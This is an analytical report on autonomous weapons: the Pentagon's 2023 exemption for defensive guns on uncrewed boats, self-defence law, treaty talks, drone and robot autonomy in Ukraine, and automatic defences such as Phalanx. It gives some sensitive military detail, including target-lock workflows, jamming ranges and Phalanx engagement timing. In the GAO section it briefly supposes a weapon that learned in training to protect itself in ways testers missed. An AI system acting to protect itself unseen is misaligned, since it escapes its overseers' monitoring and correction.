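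Kallenborn added that tanks usually have people inside. The restriction to materiel keeps the software from selecting individual people as targets, but people can still be killed, because Scharre's examples of materiel targets include aircraft and vehicles, which often have crews. If a diver swims towards the patrol boat with an explosive charge, an exempt gun is not allowed to select him as a target, but it may select a launch carrying him and five others.

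His example stretches the text somewhat. An officer who sent Spot towards the tanks to start a fight would struggle to record the cannon's intended use as defence, and rules of engagement could forbid the shot. But those rules are usually secret and commanders can change them quickly, while the exemption is public and stays in force until someone rewrites it.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, also reviewed the new directive in 2023. It objected that the Pentagon had distinguished weapons that target people from those that target equipment mainly by loosening the rules for weapons that target equipment. It conceded that an exception for intercepting sudden or massed attacks "may be legitimate". It was more concerned that the directive still allowed weapons that target people, subject to a senior review, and that the deputy defence secretary could waive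 that review "in cases of urgent military need".

That review quotes only the exemption for local defence, and mistakenly calls the weapons in it semi-autonomous. It does not discuss the paragraph on uncrewed vehicles, where the concession would be harder to make. Human Rights Watch also feared that a narrower definition of "unintended engagement" would leave out harm to civilians from a strike on something else, but the full definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage. It was right that the Pentagon had softened the purpose of testing, which was once to "ensure" that weapons work as expected and is now to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do.

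The practical effect of the exemption is difficult to judge. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. When asked again in January 2023, officials would not discuss individual weapons. The exemption may have removed a review that no programme had ever faced. But the prospect of a review may also have discouraged engineers from proposing such weapons, in which case the change matters more than the record suggests. Horowitz called the revisions "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", which is a fair description of most of them, but not of a new exemption for a whole class of weapons.

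### The update that is due

On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is meant to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), it orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public version.

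Crowell & Moring, a law firm, thinks the update could radically change the American approach, but its summary of the memorandum gives little indication of how. AI that the armed forces rely on must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is compatible with either a longer or a shorter list of exemptions. The memorandum also calls for contract terms to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system or prevent its use. These terms are aimed at suppliers, as in the Anthropic dispute, and need not affect an operator's ability to stop a gun.

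Analysts have proposed opposite changes to the definitions. Just Security calls for tightening the existing ones, while CSIS proposes counting the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including software that merges sensor data and selects targets for other machines to strike. For an uncrewed flotilla whose boats share one targeting program, the CSIS approach would direct reviewers to that program, which selects the targets. It would also extend the definition to much software that never fires a weapon.

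Readers of the new version should check the paragraph on uncrewed vehicles first, before the definitions. If the Pentagon added the words "time-critical or saturation attacks" to it, an exempt patrol boat could fire only to stop such attacks. If it deleted "materiel", the boat could also target people, such as swimmers. The Pentagon is also more likely to make such changes now that it reviews the text every year than when it had ten years before it had to reissue it.

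### How closely the Pentagon follows its own guidelines

A weapon that does not go through the senior review depends more heavily on ordinary testing and on the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the plan's progress.

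GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the scale of the task: by February the department had reported 378 uses of AI. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects. Some of these identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports the answers:

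| Answer from the ten officials | Number |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment | 3 |

The six tenets, from a 2021 memo, cover oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage and that the memo is not a department instruction.

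These answers do not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because GAO was asking about the memo. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to give a rate for the department, and a careful team should find risks before deployment. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because if a weapon has learned in training to protect itself in ways its testers missed, someone has to be watching it in service to find out.

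The office that should be helping these teams had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Of the plan's 64 efforts, 29 were incomplete in April. The council where the services discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on staffing and on a charter for the council, but by 22 October it had carried out neither, NPR reported.

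Hegseth had already said in January, speaking about military AI in general, that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A department that believes this is unlikely to restore a senior review it has already dropped.

### Whether a state may shoot to save an empty boat

The directive is an internal policy, so an exemption from it cannot make a shot lawful. In a war between states, armed forces may attack enemy warships and military aircraft even if these are not attacking anything, so the patrol boat's gun may fire at one without a claim of self-defence. The usual duties to spare civilians and people who surrender still apply. Self-defence becomes the central legal question in peacetime, or in a stand-off that neither government calls a war.

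Article 51 of the United Nations Charter gives the right of self-defence to states, and armed forces authorise commanders to exercise it for their units. An uncrewed boat has no rights of its own, so the question is whether a state, or an officer acting for it, may use force to protect the boat.

Article 51 applies when "an armed attack occurs". In its 1986 judgment in the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice distinguished the gravest uses of force, which count as armed attacks, from lesser ones. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, it accepted that the mining of a single military vessel might be enough, but that vessel was a crewed American frigate, and the mine injured ten people aboard. On a narrow view of the law, hauling a small drone out of the water is illegal but falls well short of an armed attack. The United States takes the wider view that any unlawful use of force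 can justify self-defence. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression gives this view some support, since it lists attacks on a state's "marine and air fleets" without requiring anyone to be aboard. Opponents can answer that the word "fleets" does not cover a single drone.

Unit self-defence is broader in practice. The American standing rules of engagement give commanders the right and the obligation to respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act includes force against US forces or designated property, so an attack on an uncrewed boat can qualify even if nobody is in danger. But the right belongs to a commander who judges the situation. If a program fires while the communications link is down, the commander's only judgement was to approve the program's firing rule before the boat left port.

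The rule would have to enable the machine to identify an imminent attack. The classic test comes from American diplomatic letters about the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The American rules are looser, and allow an attack to be imminent without being immediate. Either test is difficult to apply in software when the threat is theft. People who come alongside an unmanned boat in a launch may want to steal it, photograph it, or find out whether it has been abandoned. A crew could call out to them and watch what they did next.

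Force must also be necessary, which means that nothing milder would work. The absence of a crew makes a large difference here, because an uncrewed boat can wipe its memory and scuttle itself without hurting anyone, whereas nobody expects sailors to sink their own ship to avoid a fight. A government could reasonably object to a rule that the boat must always give way, on the grounds that it shouldn't have to destroy its own property to placate a thief. But that is a much weaker reason for killing the thief when the boat could have sounded a siren and left.

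The requirement of proportionality is less clear, because lawyers use the word for different comparisons. In the law of self-defence, it usually limits force to what is needed to end the attack. If only gunfire would keep six boarders off the patrol boat, gunfire could be proportionate under this test, even though it might kill all six to protect a machine. Policing standards instead compare the harm caused by force with what the force protects. The United Nations' 1990 principles on the use of firearms by police permit intentional lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. The Pentagon's rules for its own guards fall between the two. They allow deadly force in defence of property, but only for special categories such as assets vital to national security, which might include a boat carrying secret codes but would not include a $400 drone.

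Political leaders may apply a stricter standard than their lawyers do. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because about 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He had hours to decide whether to retaliate, but if the drone had carried an automatic gun, he would have had no chance to decide whether it should fire.

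Sovereign immunity prevents one state from boarding or seizing another's warships, but an uncrewed patrol boat may not count as a warship. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to be, among other things, "manned by a crew" under military discipline. Taken literally, that excludes an uncrewed boat, though the opposing argument is that the operators ashore are its crew. The dispute matters in wartime because, by tradition, only warships may carry out attacks at sea. It matters less for immunity because the convention also protects ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service, and this rule doesn't mention a crew. The patrol boat is so probably immune on the high seas even if it is not a warship. A small underwater glider is a harder case because it may not be a ship at all.

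But immunity only makes the seizure unlawful. The owner can protest and demand the boat back with compensation, but needs a separate legal ground to open fire. Uncrewed military aircraft have similar protection over the high seas. However, the 1944 Chicago Convention forbids state aircraft to fly over another country without permission. If a trespassing drone shot at the fighter sent to remove it, the drone's government would have a poor claim to self-defence.

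These rules can permit some force in defence of uncrewed craft, particularly against other machines. Shooting down an empty drone that is about to ram an empty boat raises few problems of necessity or proportionality. Firing on people in peacetime to save only equipment is much harder to justify, because the boat will nearly always have had another way to avoid harm. The 2023 exemption treats both cases alike, because the drone and a launch full of people are both materiel targets.

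### Two more years of treaty talks

A treaty could draw that distinction for everyone, but because of a long-standing division among countries, the UN weapons convention's Review Conference in November 2026 produced only two more years of talks. In 2023 Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries that regarded a new treaty as necessary, urgent and achievable, and the International Committee of the Red Cross agreed. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called since 2018 for limits on weapons that could attack people on their own, and described them as "morally repugnant". Most supporters want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch would ban those that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people.

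The United States opposed negotiations on new law and proposed a voluntary code of conduct in 2021, which won little support. American diplomats have argued that the existing law of war applies to these weapons and that autonomy can make attacks more accurate. Russia has likewise maintained that existing law is sufficient. In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the only countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution that set up further consultations, while 166 voted in favour. The weapons convention works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement there even against a majority of that size.

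The experts' draft in Geneva classifies weapons by what they can do, so it has no separate category for defensive ones. The American directive classifies them by intended purpose. It exempts a gun from senior review if the Pentagon intends it to defend a vessel, but not if the same gun is meant to hunt for targets. A defensive gun on an uncrewed boat could therefore skip the Pentagon's review and still count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the Geneva draft.

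Being in that category would subject the gun to whatever rules the experts eventually agree on, but would not in itself make it illegal. Those rules could still treat defence more leniently. Türkiye reads the text as permitting autonomous self-protection. If other governments adopt that reading, the experts will have to decide whether self-protection includes gunfire.

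## How much autonomy attack drones and ground robots have in current wars

In most drone attacks in Ukraine, a person picks the target, and software may then steer the drone on its final approach. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have also tried drones that pick targets themselves, but the evidence suggests that this has been limited to tests and small batches. In the available descriptions of how armed ground robots are controlled, a remote operator drives the robot and fires its gun.

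An automatic gun defending an uncrewed boat would need much the same software as a drone that blows itself up on impact, because both must find an object, classify it and aim at it. Such drones are therefore relevant to this report, even though they do not protect themselves.

### How a drone finishes an attack alone

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from a camera in the nose. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from early 2025, describes how a pilot uses the VGI-9, one of the most common targeting kits:

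1. The pilot enters a PIN code before the mission. Without it, an enemy who captures the drone can't use the targeting function.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area and watches the signal quality on the screen. If jamming sets in on the way, a cruise control can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it is through.
3. The pilot searches the video for a target, with an enlarged view in one corner, and decides what to attack.
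4. The pilot switches on the lock. The software memorises the target's image, finds it again in each new frame and steers towards it, even if the target moves.
5. If the link holds, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards, say, the thinnest armour on a tank. If the link drops, the drone carries on by itself.

A drone that steers itself to a target after the pilot locks onto it is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. CSIS nevertheless calls an attack "a fully autonomous strike" if the pilot makes no corrections after the lock. Counts of "autonomous" strikes may therefore include many in which a pilot chose the target.

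The lock gets round several problems with the pilot's link to the drone. Russian jammers beside valuable equipment typically cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. A drone flying at 25 metres a second crosses 300 metres in 12 seconds, so if the pilot locks the target from outside the jammed area, the drone has to guide itself only briefly. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, in which time a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres. The Hornet strike drone can also lose its satellite connection when it dives steeply, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider in an interview relayed by UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*.

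The disadvantage is that nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost, even if an ambulance parks beside the tank or the crew climbs out to surrender. The lock can also fail. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved into a pile of debris at the last minute, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

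CSIS reports that in 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about one for every 200 of the nearly two million drones its industry built that year. The share has probably grown a good deal since then. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, said that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use at the front, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). His figure counts products, some of which only analyse video, rather than individual drones that can lock onto a target.

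### Where the hit rates come from

According to CSIS, AI-enabled navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not on a trial in which the same pilots attacked the same targets with and without the software.

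If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, an army needs 1/*p* drones on average for each success, which is five to ten drones at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones. This roughly matches what CSIS's interviewees said, that one or two drones now often do what used to take eight or nine. Both sets of figures come from the same study, so the match shows only that they are consistent with each other.

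CSIS also writes that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed", which is true only if 20 per cent succeeded without the software. If 10 per cent did, the increase would be seven- or eightfold. Highly skilled pilots, who according to the same study succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without the software, would succeed 1.4 to 2.7 times as often with it. The lock therefore helps novices much more than experts, and the size of the gain depends on which pilots CSIS's interviewees had in mind.

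The reported success rate of drones that lock onto targets depends on which drones are counted. Suppose a brigade launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough for the pilot to see and lock a target, and 30 of those hit. The lock's manufacturer could truthfully claim a success rate of 75 per cent by counting only the drones that locked a target, while the brigade, counting every launch, would report 30 per cent. This is a realistic concern, because a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that crews struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target at all, and called the technology "raw". A hit may also fail to destroy the target. According to CSIS, the drone will probably strike a tank somewhere, but not necessarily where the strike would destroy it.

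Sources disagree even on the distance at which the software can recognise a target. CSIS gives an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions, while the same manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The camera may explain the difference. With a 90-degree lens and a picture 720 pixels wide, a vehicle six metres long covers only about four pixels at 500 metres. With a 20-degree lens, it would cover 12 pixels even at 1 km. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels across.

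Terminal guidance very likely helps, since lost links and delayed video cause failures, but how much it helps is uncertain. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells a target lock for as little as $150, told The Strategist that the industry needs standard benchmarks for battlefield performance.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known early claim that a drone hunted people by itself comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2021 the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo, described fighting in 2020 in which the Tripoli government's forces drove back those of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives at its target. The panel said it was programmed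 to attack without needing a data link to its operator, a capability the report called "fire, forget and find".

The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, though news outlets soon ran headlines saying that a robot had killed people on its own initiative. The word "or" in the panel's account leaves open which weapon attacked the convoys. The panel described how the drones were programmed but did not identify an attack in which one of them had chosen the target.

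The panel published photographs of a wrecked Kargu-2. They are good evidence that somebody had brought the weapon to Libya, which was the panel's main concern, but they can't show which mode the drone was in. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised both autonomous and manual modes. Its chief executive later said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious reason to say so, but nobody has produced flight data that contradicts him.

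### The test near Chasiv Yar

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, made a much more explicit claim in a New Scientist article of 10 June 2026, listed by the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). He said that about two years earlier his drones had flown to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator Mode". "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), there were ten drones, and they reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

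If this account is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons on any reasonable definition, because software selected the victims after people chose the area and the time. However, the evidence is largely the word of one drone manufacturer. *Line Crossed?* states that he has "confirmed" the killings, but he also made the original claim. He may benefit from the publicity, although admitting to such a test also carries some legal risk.

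The Ukrainian government has not confirmed reports that fully autonomous drones killed people in Ukraine, and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine bans its drones from autonomously making the final choice of a human target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers two years*, though officials have talked to companies about relaxing the rule. A government is unlikely to disclose a violation of its own ban, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

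Kokhanovskyy said that the drones had no video feed or any other connection, so they could not have reported what they hit. The count of two dead must have come from elsewhere, perhaps a reconnaissance drone or soldiers who reached the place later. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but in mid-2024 the Russians were attacking Chasiv Yar. Either the date is wrong or the "counteroffensive" was a local counter-attack.

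Kokhanovskyy said his company has not repeated the test. According to Tom's Hardware, an academic interviewed by New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop. That is possible, but the ban would also explain why the company has not run it again.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the report relied on Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from this drone and others of its type, the Molniya. The physical evidence is therefore much better than for Libya or Chasiv Yar, although it comes from one side in the war.

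Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators could read the drone's software because the Russians had not encrypted it. They found terrain images for navigation and code that listed the classes of object the drone should attack. Air defence officers said the drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from photographs that the onboard computers were its Jetson Orin modules, but it had no way of knowing what the software did.

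Operators sent the Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians to a particular petrol station, The Insider reports, and its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, chose where to strike. Headlines typically called the drone fully autonomous, as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) did. If the operators' target was the station and the software only chose an aim point within it, this was an advanced form of terminal guidance. If the software would have attacked any propane tank it came across, in the next street or on a passing lorry, it was selecting targets from a class, and the drone was an autonomous weapon. The list of object classes makes the second reading plausible. To settle this, investigators would need to know how large an area the drone could search and what it would have done if it had found no tank at the station.

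Before it could reach a tank, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The software did not select the three people killed as targets, and a drone on a fixed course could have killed them in the same way. Whoever sent the drone to a petrol station in a city is responsible for that choice, regardless of how its last seconds of flight were controlled.

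Tom's Hardware reports that the defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition. Ukraine has also been testing similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times that Kyiv had tried a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware also mentions that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers autonomously in 2024, but its wording leaves it unclear whether Fedorov said this too. If he did, a former minister supports Kokhanovskyy's claim.

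### What footage and wreckage can show

Video of a drone strike may not show whether a person or software picked the target. When The Fourth Law demonstrated its target lock to CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around it. Software that had found the truck without a pilot could draw an identical square. In both cases, the picture may break up before impact, and a second drone filming from above would record the same dive. Armies also choose which clips to release, and these rarely include the minutes before the lock, when the target is picked.

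Wreckage is limited evidence of how autonomous a drone was, because the same parts could support a pilot's choices or replace them. A Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, said Russia's upgraded Shahed, the MS001, "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. He based this partly on the Jetson Orin computer inside it. But a Shahed wreck from June 2025 contained the same kind of computer and a radio modem that let an operator steer the drone by hand from up to 150 km away, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*.

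A drone without a radio can't have had a pilot at the end of its flight, but someone may have loaded a picture of one specific building before launch. Readable code is better evidence because it shows which classes of object the software could attack, though it may not show which mode was in use if the drone had several. The most useful record would be a log showing when the drone locked onto its target and whether a command from the pilot triggered the lock. The explosion usually destroys any log on board, and if the drone had no radio link, there is no log on the ground either. Gerald Mako warns in an August article in Small Wars Journal that this makes violations of the law of war harder to prove and easier to deny.

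### Forecasts and doubts

Officials, makers and analysts have disagreed widely about whether fully autonomous drones exist. In early 2025 CSIS wrote that autonomy was not yet present on the Ukrainian battlefield. In June the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side had used AI drones "at scale". But the institute also relayed a report that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day that selected their own targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike. At that rate Russia would have used 900 to 1,500 a month, which is a lot for a test but a very small share of the millions of drones used in the war.

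The type was probably the V2U, which CSIS later described as the closest anyone had come to full autonomy. The institute was right to be cautious because the effectiveness of such drones was unknown. Its conclusion that it was premature to expect an immediate AI revolution also holds up well for that year, but is much less useful as a guide to late 2026.

In autumn 2025 Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, told the BBC that a system able to find and destroy targets by itself did not exist yet, but added, "We have partly implemented it in some devices" (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). In the same article Azhnyuk, who sells the technology, predicted that there could be thousands of such systems by the end of 2026. The reports from August and September 2026 describe tests rather than thousands of working weapons.

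Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts in early 2026 and concluded that fully autonomous weapons "don't exist yet". One interviewee, a drone developer for the National Guard who uses the name Walrus, disagreed, saying that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. In August Zhluktenko said that all systems on the battlefield still largely kept a human in control. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which reports the same interview, adds that this applied especially to choosing the target. The report on Zaporizhzhia came later that month.

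Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. CSIS counts a system as autonomous if it can achieve goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. A drone that looks for propane tanks in a few streets would not meet that standard, but it could still meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, from September 2026, an expert says it is too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons because operators will still be needed. He then describes a drone that an operator guides to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own. If the drone also attacks without the operator's approval, it would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

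The sceptics' doubts about reliability are better supported. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, including Russian tanks in fields. Tsvok said that the software analysing Ukraine's battlefield video detects about 70 per cent of enemy hardware. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, claimed that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty, but the certainty a program displays is not a measure of how often it is right. Neither Tsvok nor Hipp said how often the software mistakes something harmless for a target, which is the most important figure for an autonomous weapon. False alarms matter more for an attack drone than for video analysis, because an analyst can discard them, whereas a drone that acts on one explodes.

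### Ground robots and who fires their guns

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. Some of the robots carried machine guns and others cleared mines. They destroyed the positions, and the surviving machines drove back behind Ukrainian lines, according to CSIS. People controlled the robots manually and remotely throughout.

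In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only ground robots and drones. He said the defenders surrendered and Ukraine suffered no casualties. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* points out that "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous", and compares the operation with the one at Lyptsi. Zelensky's account comes from a speech to defence workers, whose products he had reason to celebrate. The surrender suggests why a commander would want a person at the controls. An operator can recognise that soldiers are surrendering and stop shooting, while an autonomous gun would need software that could do the same.

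Zelensky also said that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year, or about 240 a day. That total doesn't distinguish assaults from deliveries of food and ammunition. The Public's *The Ukrainian Armed Forces are deploying swarms of drones* reports that a unit of the Third Assault Brigade has carried out 164 attacks with robots carrying large explosive charges, also by remote control. The unit estimates that these attacks would otherwise have taken 2,300 soldiers, about 14 per attack. The estimate deserves some caution because The Public is a little-known site and the unit is praising its own work.

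The guns themselves are closer to automatic fire than the operations suggest. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people by themselves. The company has left out automatic shooting because the software may not be able to tell Ukrainian soldiers from Russians, who may be wearing the same uniform. "We can enable it," a company representative called Vadym told the BBC, once soldiers have given enough feedback to show when it is safe. The Strategist reports that Ukraine is adding similar detection software to ground robots. All that remains for the operator is to decide whether to fire, and an update could remove that step. (Automatic turrets that protect fixed sites have a longer history, and a different safety record.)

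When a robot holds a trench alone, a person decides whether protecting it justifies killing someone, as long as its guns remain under remote control.

### The state of deployment in Ukraine

| System | What people decide | Scale of use | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone without a lock | The target and the whole flight | The great majority of drones in 2024 | Good: many operators describe it |
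| Drone with terminal guidance | The target; the pilot may be unable to call off the attack after the link drops | 10,000 ordered by Ukraine in 2024; many more by 2026, but no reliable total | Good that it is common, weak on hit rates |
| Long-range drone on a planned route | The target and the route; sometimes also the final approach | Regular use by both sides | Good for routes, patchy for the final approach |
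| Drone that finds its own target or aim point | The area or site, and the classes of object to attack | Tests and small batches; a reported 30 to 50 launches a day of one Russian type in May 2025 | Moderate: wreckage and code, but examined by one side |
| Drone that attacks everything in an area | The area and the time | One reported test with ten drones in about mid-2024 | Weak: mainly one manufacturer's word |
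| Armed ground robot | Movement and fire; software may detect and track | A small part of at least 22,000 missions in early 2026 | Good on remote control, weak on numbers and results |

Long-range drones fly long distances without a pilot, which people often mistake for autonomy. Ukraine's planners may give such a drone more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences, and it can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. One of the most successful types, the Lyutyi, has hit Russian oil refineries, but CSIS found that its final approach was mainly manual. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that in the Spiderweb raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, drones that lost their signal followed a planned route and armed their warheads automatically when they detected a target. Planners had chosen the bases, but that description doesn't make clear whether the software then picked individual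 aircraft.

### Other wars

The evidence from other current wars is much thinner. Small Wars Journal's August article mentions AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war and says that under American practice a human keeps the final decision to engage. It gives no example from the war, so it is better evidence of policy than of what happened. The standard Shahed-136, which Iran designed, flies without a pilot to coordinates entered before launch and doesn't select its own target. In Sudan's civil war, the army's best-known armed drone is the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which crews fly remotely.

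In Israel's war in Gaza, the main controversy has been about software that recommends targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers are right, software largely selected the people to be killed, though crewed aircraft could drop the bombs. No single weapon in that process would count as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but the process as a whole would fall under CSIS's proposed wider definition.

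## Automatic defences in service and their accident record

The US Navy installed the first Phalanx gun on an aircraft carrier, USS Coral Sea, in 1980, according to its fact sheet *MK 15* (2021). Automatic fire therefore has a service record of more than 45 years, nearly all of it from weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against missiles, rockets and aircraft. These weapons have stopped real attacks, and some have killed people on their own side.

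### One engagement by a Phalanx gun

The Phalanx is a ship's last defence against attacks that its longer-range missiles have failed to stop. It combines a 20 mm gun with its own radars and computer. The US Navy calls it the only deployed gun of its type that can carry out every step of an engagement by itself, although the Dutch-built Goalkeeper works in much the same way.

Suppose the crew has switched on the automatic mode and a missile approaches at 300 metres a second.

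1. The search radar detects the missile and measures its distance, direction and speed.
2. The computer works out whether the object is coming closer, whether it is fast enough to count as a threat, and whether it could hit the ship.
3. A second radar tracks the missile more precisely, and the gun turns towards the point where its shells should meet it.
4. The gun fires 75 shells a second. Military Wiki's *Phalanx CIWS* gives an effective range of 1,486 metres and a muzzle velocity of 1,100 metres a second. Ignoring air resistance, the first shells need 1.35 seconds to travel that far, while the missile covers about 405 metres. The gun therefore has to open fire when the missile is about 1,890 metres away.
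5. The radar follows the shells as well as the missile, and the computer corrects the aim to close the gap between them.
6. The computer assesses whether the missile is still a threat, and either keeps firing or stops and looks for the next target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists ceasing fire among the automatic functions.

If the gun must stop the missile before it comes within 500 metres, it can fire for 3.3 seconds, which is about 250 shells. Continuous fire empties a full magazine of 1,550 shells in about 21 seconds.

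None of these steps checks whether the object is friendly. The Phalanx has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, so the crew has to keep the automatic mode off when friendly aircraft are close.

In 1999 the U.S. Navy began installing a version of the Phalanx gun that has a camera and can also fire at fast boats, helicopters and drones. According to an older Navy description, it fires at these targets through a "man-in-the-loop system". If an uncrewed patrol boat fired automatically at approaching craft, its software would therefore be making a decision that the Navy gave to a sailor even when a crew's lives were at stake.

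### How the other weapons differ

| Weapon | What it guards | What it can fire at automatically | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | The ship it is on | Missiles and fast aircraft | Switch it on; make the decision for boats and slow aircraft |
| Aegis | The ship and others nearby | Missiles and aircraft that match rules the crew has entered | Choose the mode, write the rules, and can block a launch |
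| Patriot | Bases, cities and troops | Mainly ballistic missiles | Supervise; normally decide on each launch at an aircraft |
| Trophy | The armoured vehicle it is on | Rockets and anti-tank missiles about to hit | Switch it on |
| South Korean sentry guns | Borders, bases and other sites | People, if the owner enabled that mode | Approve fire from a distance |
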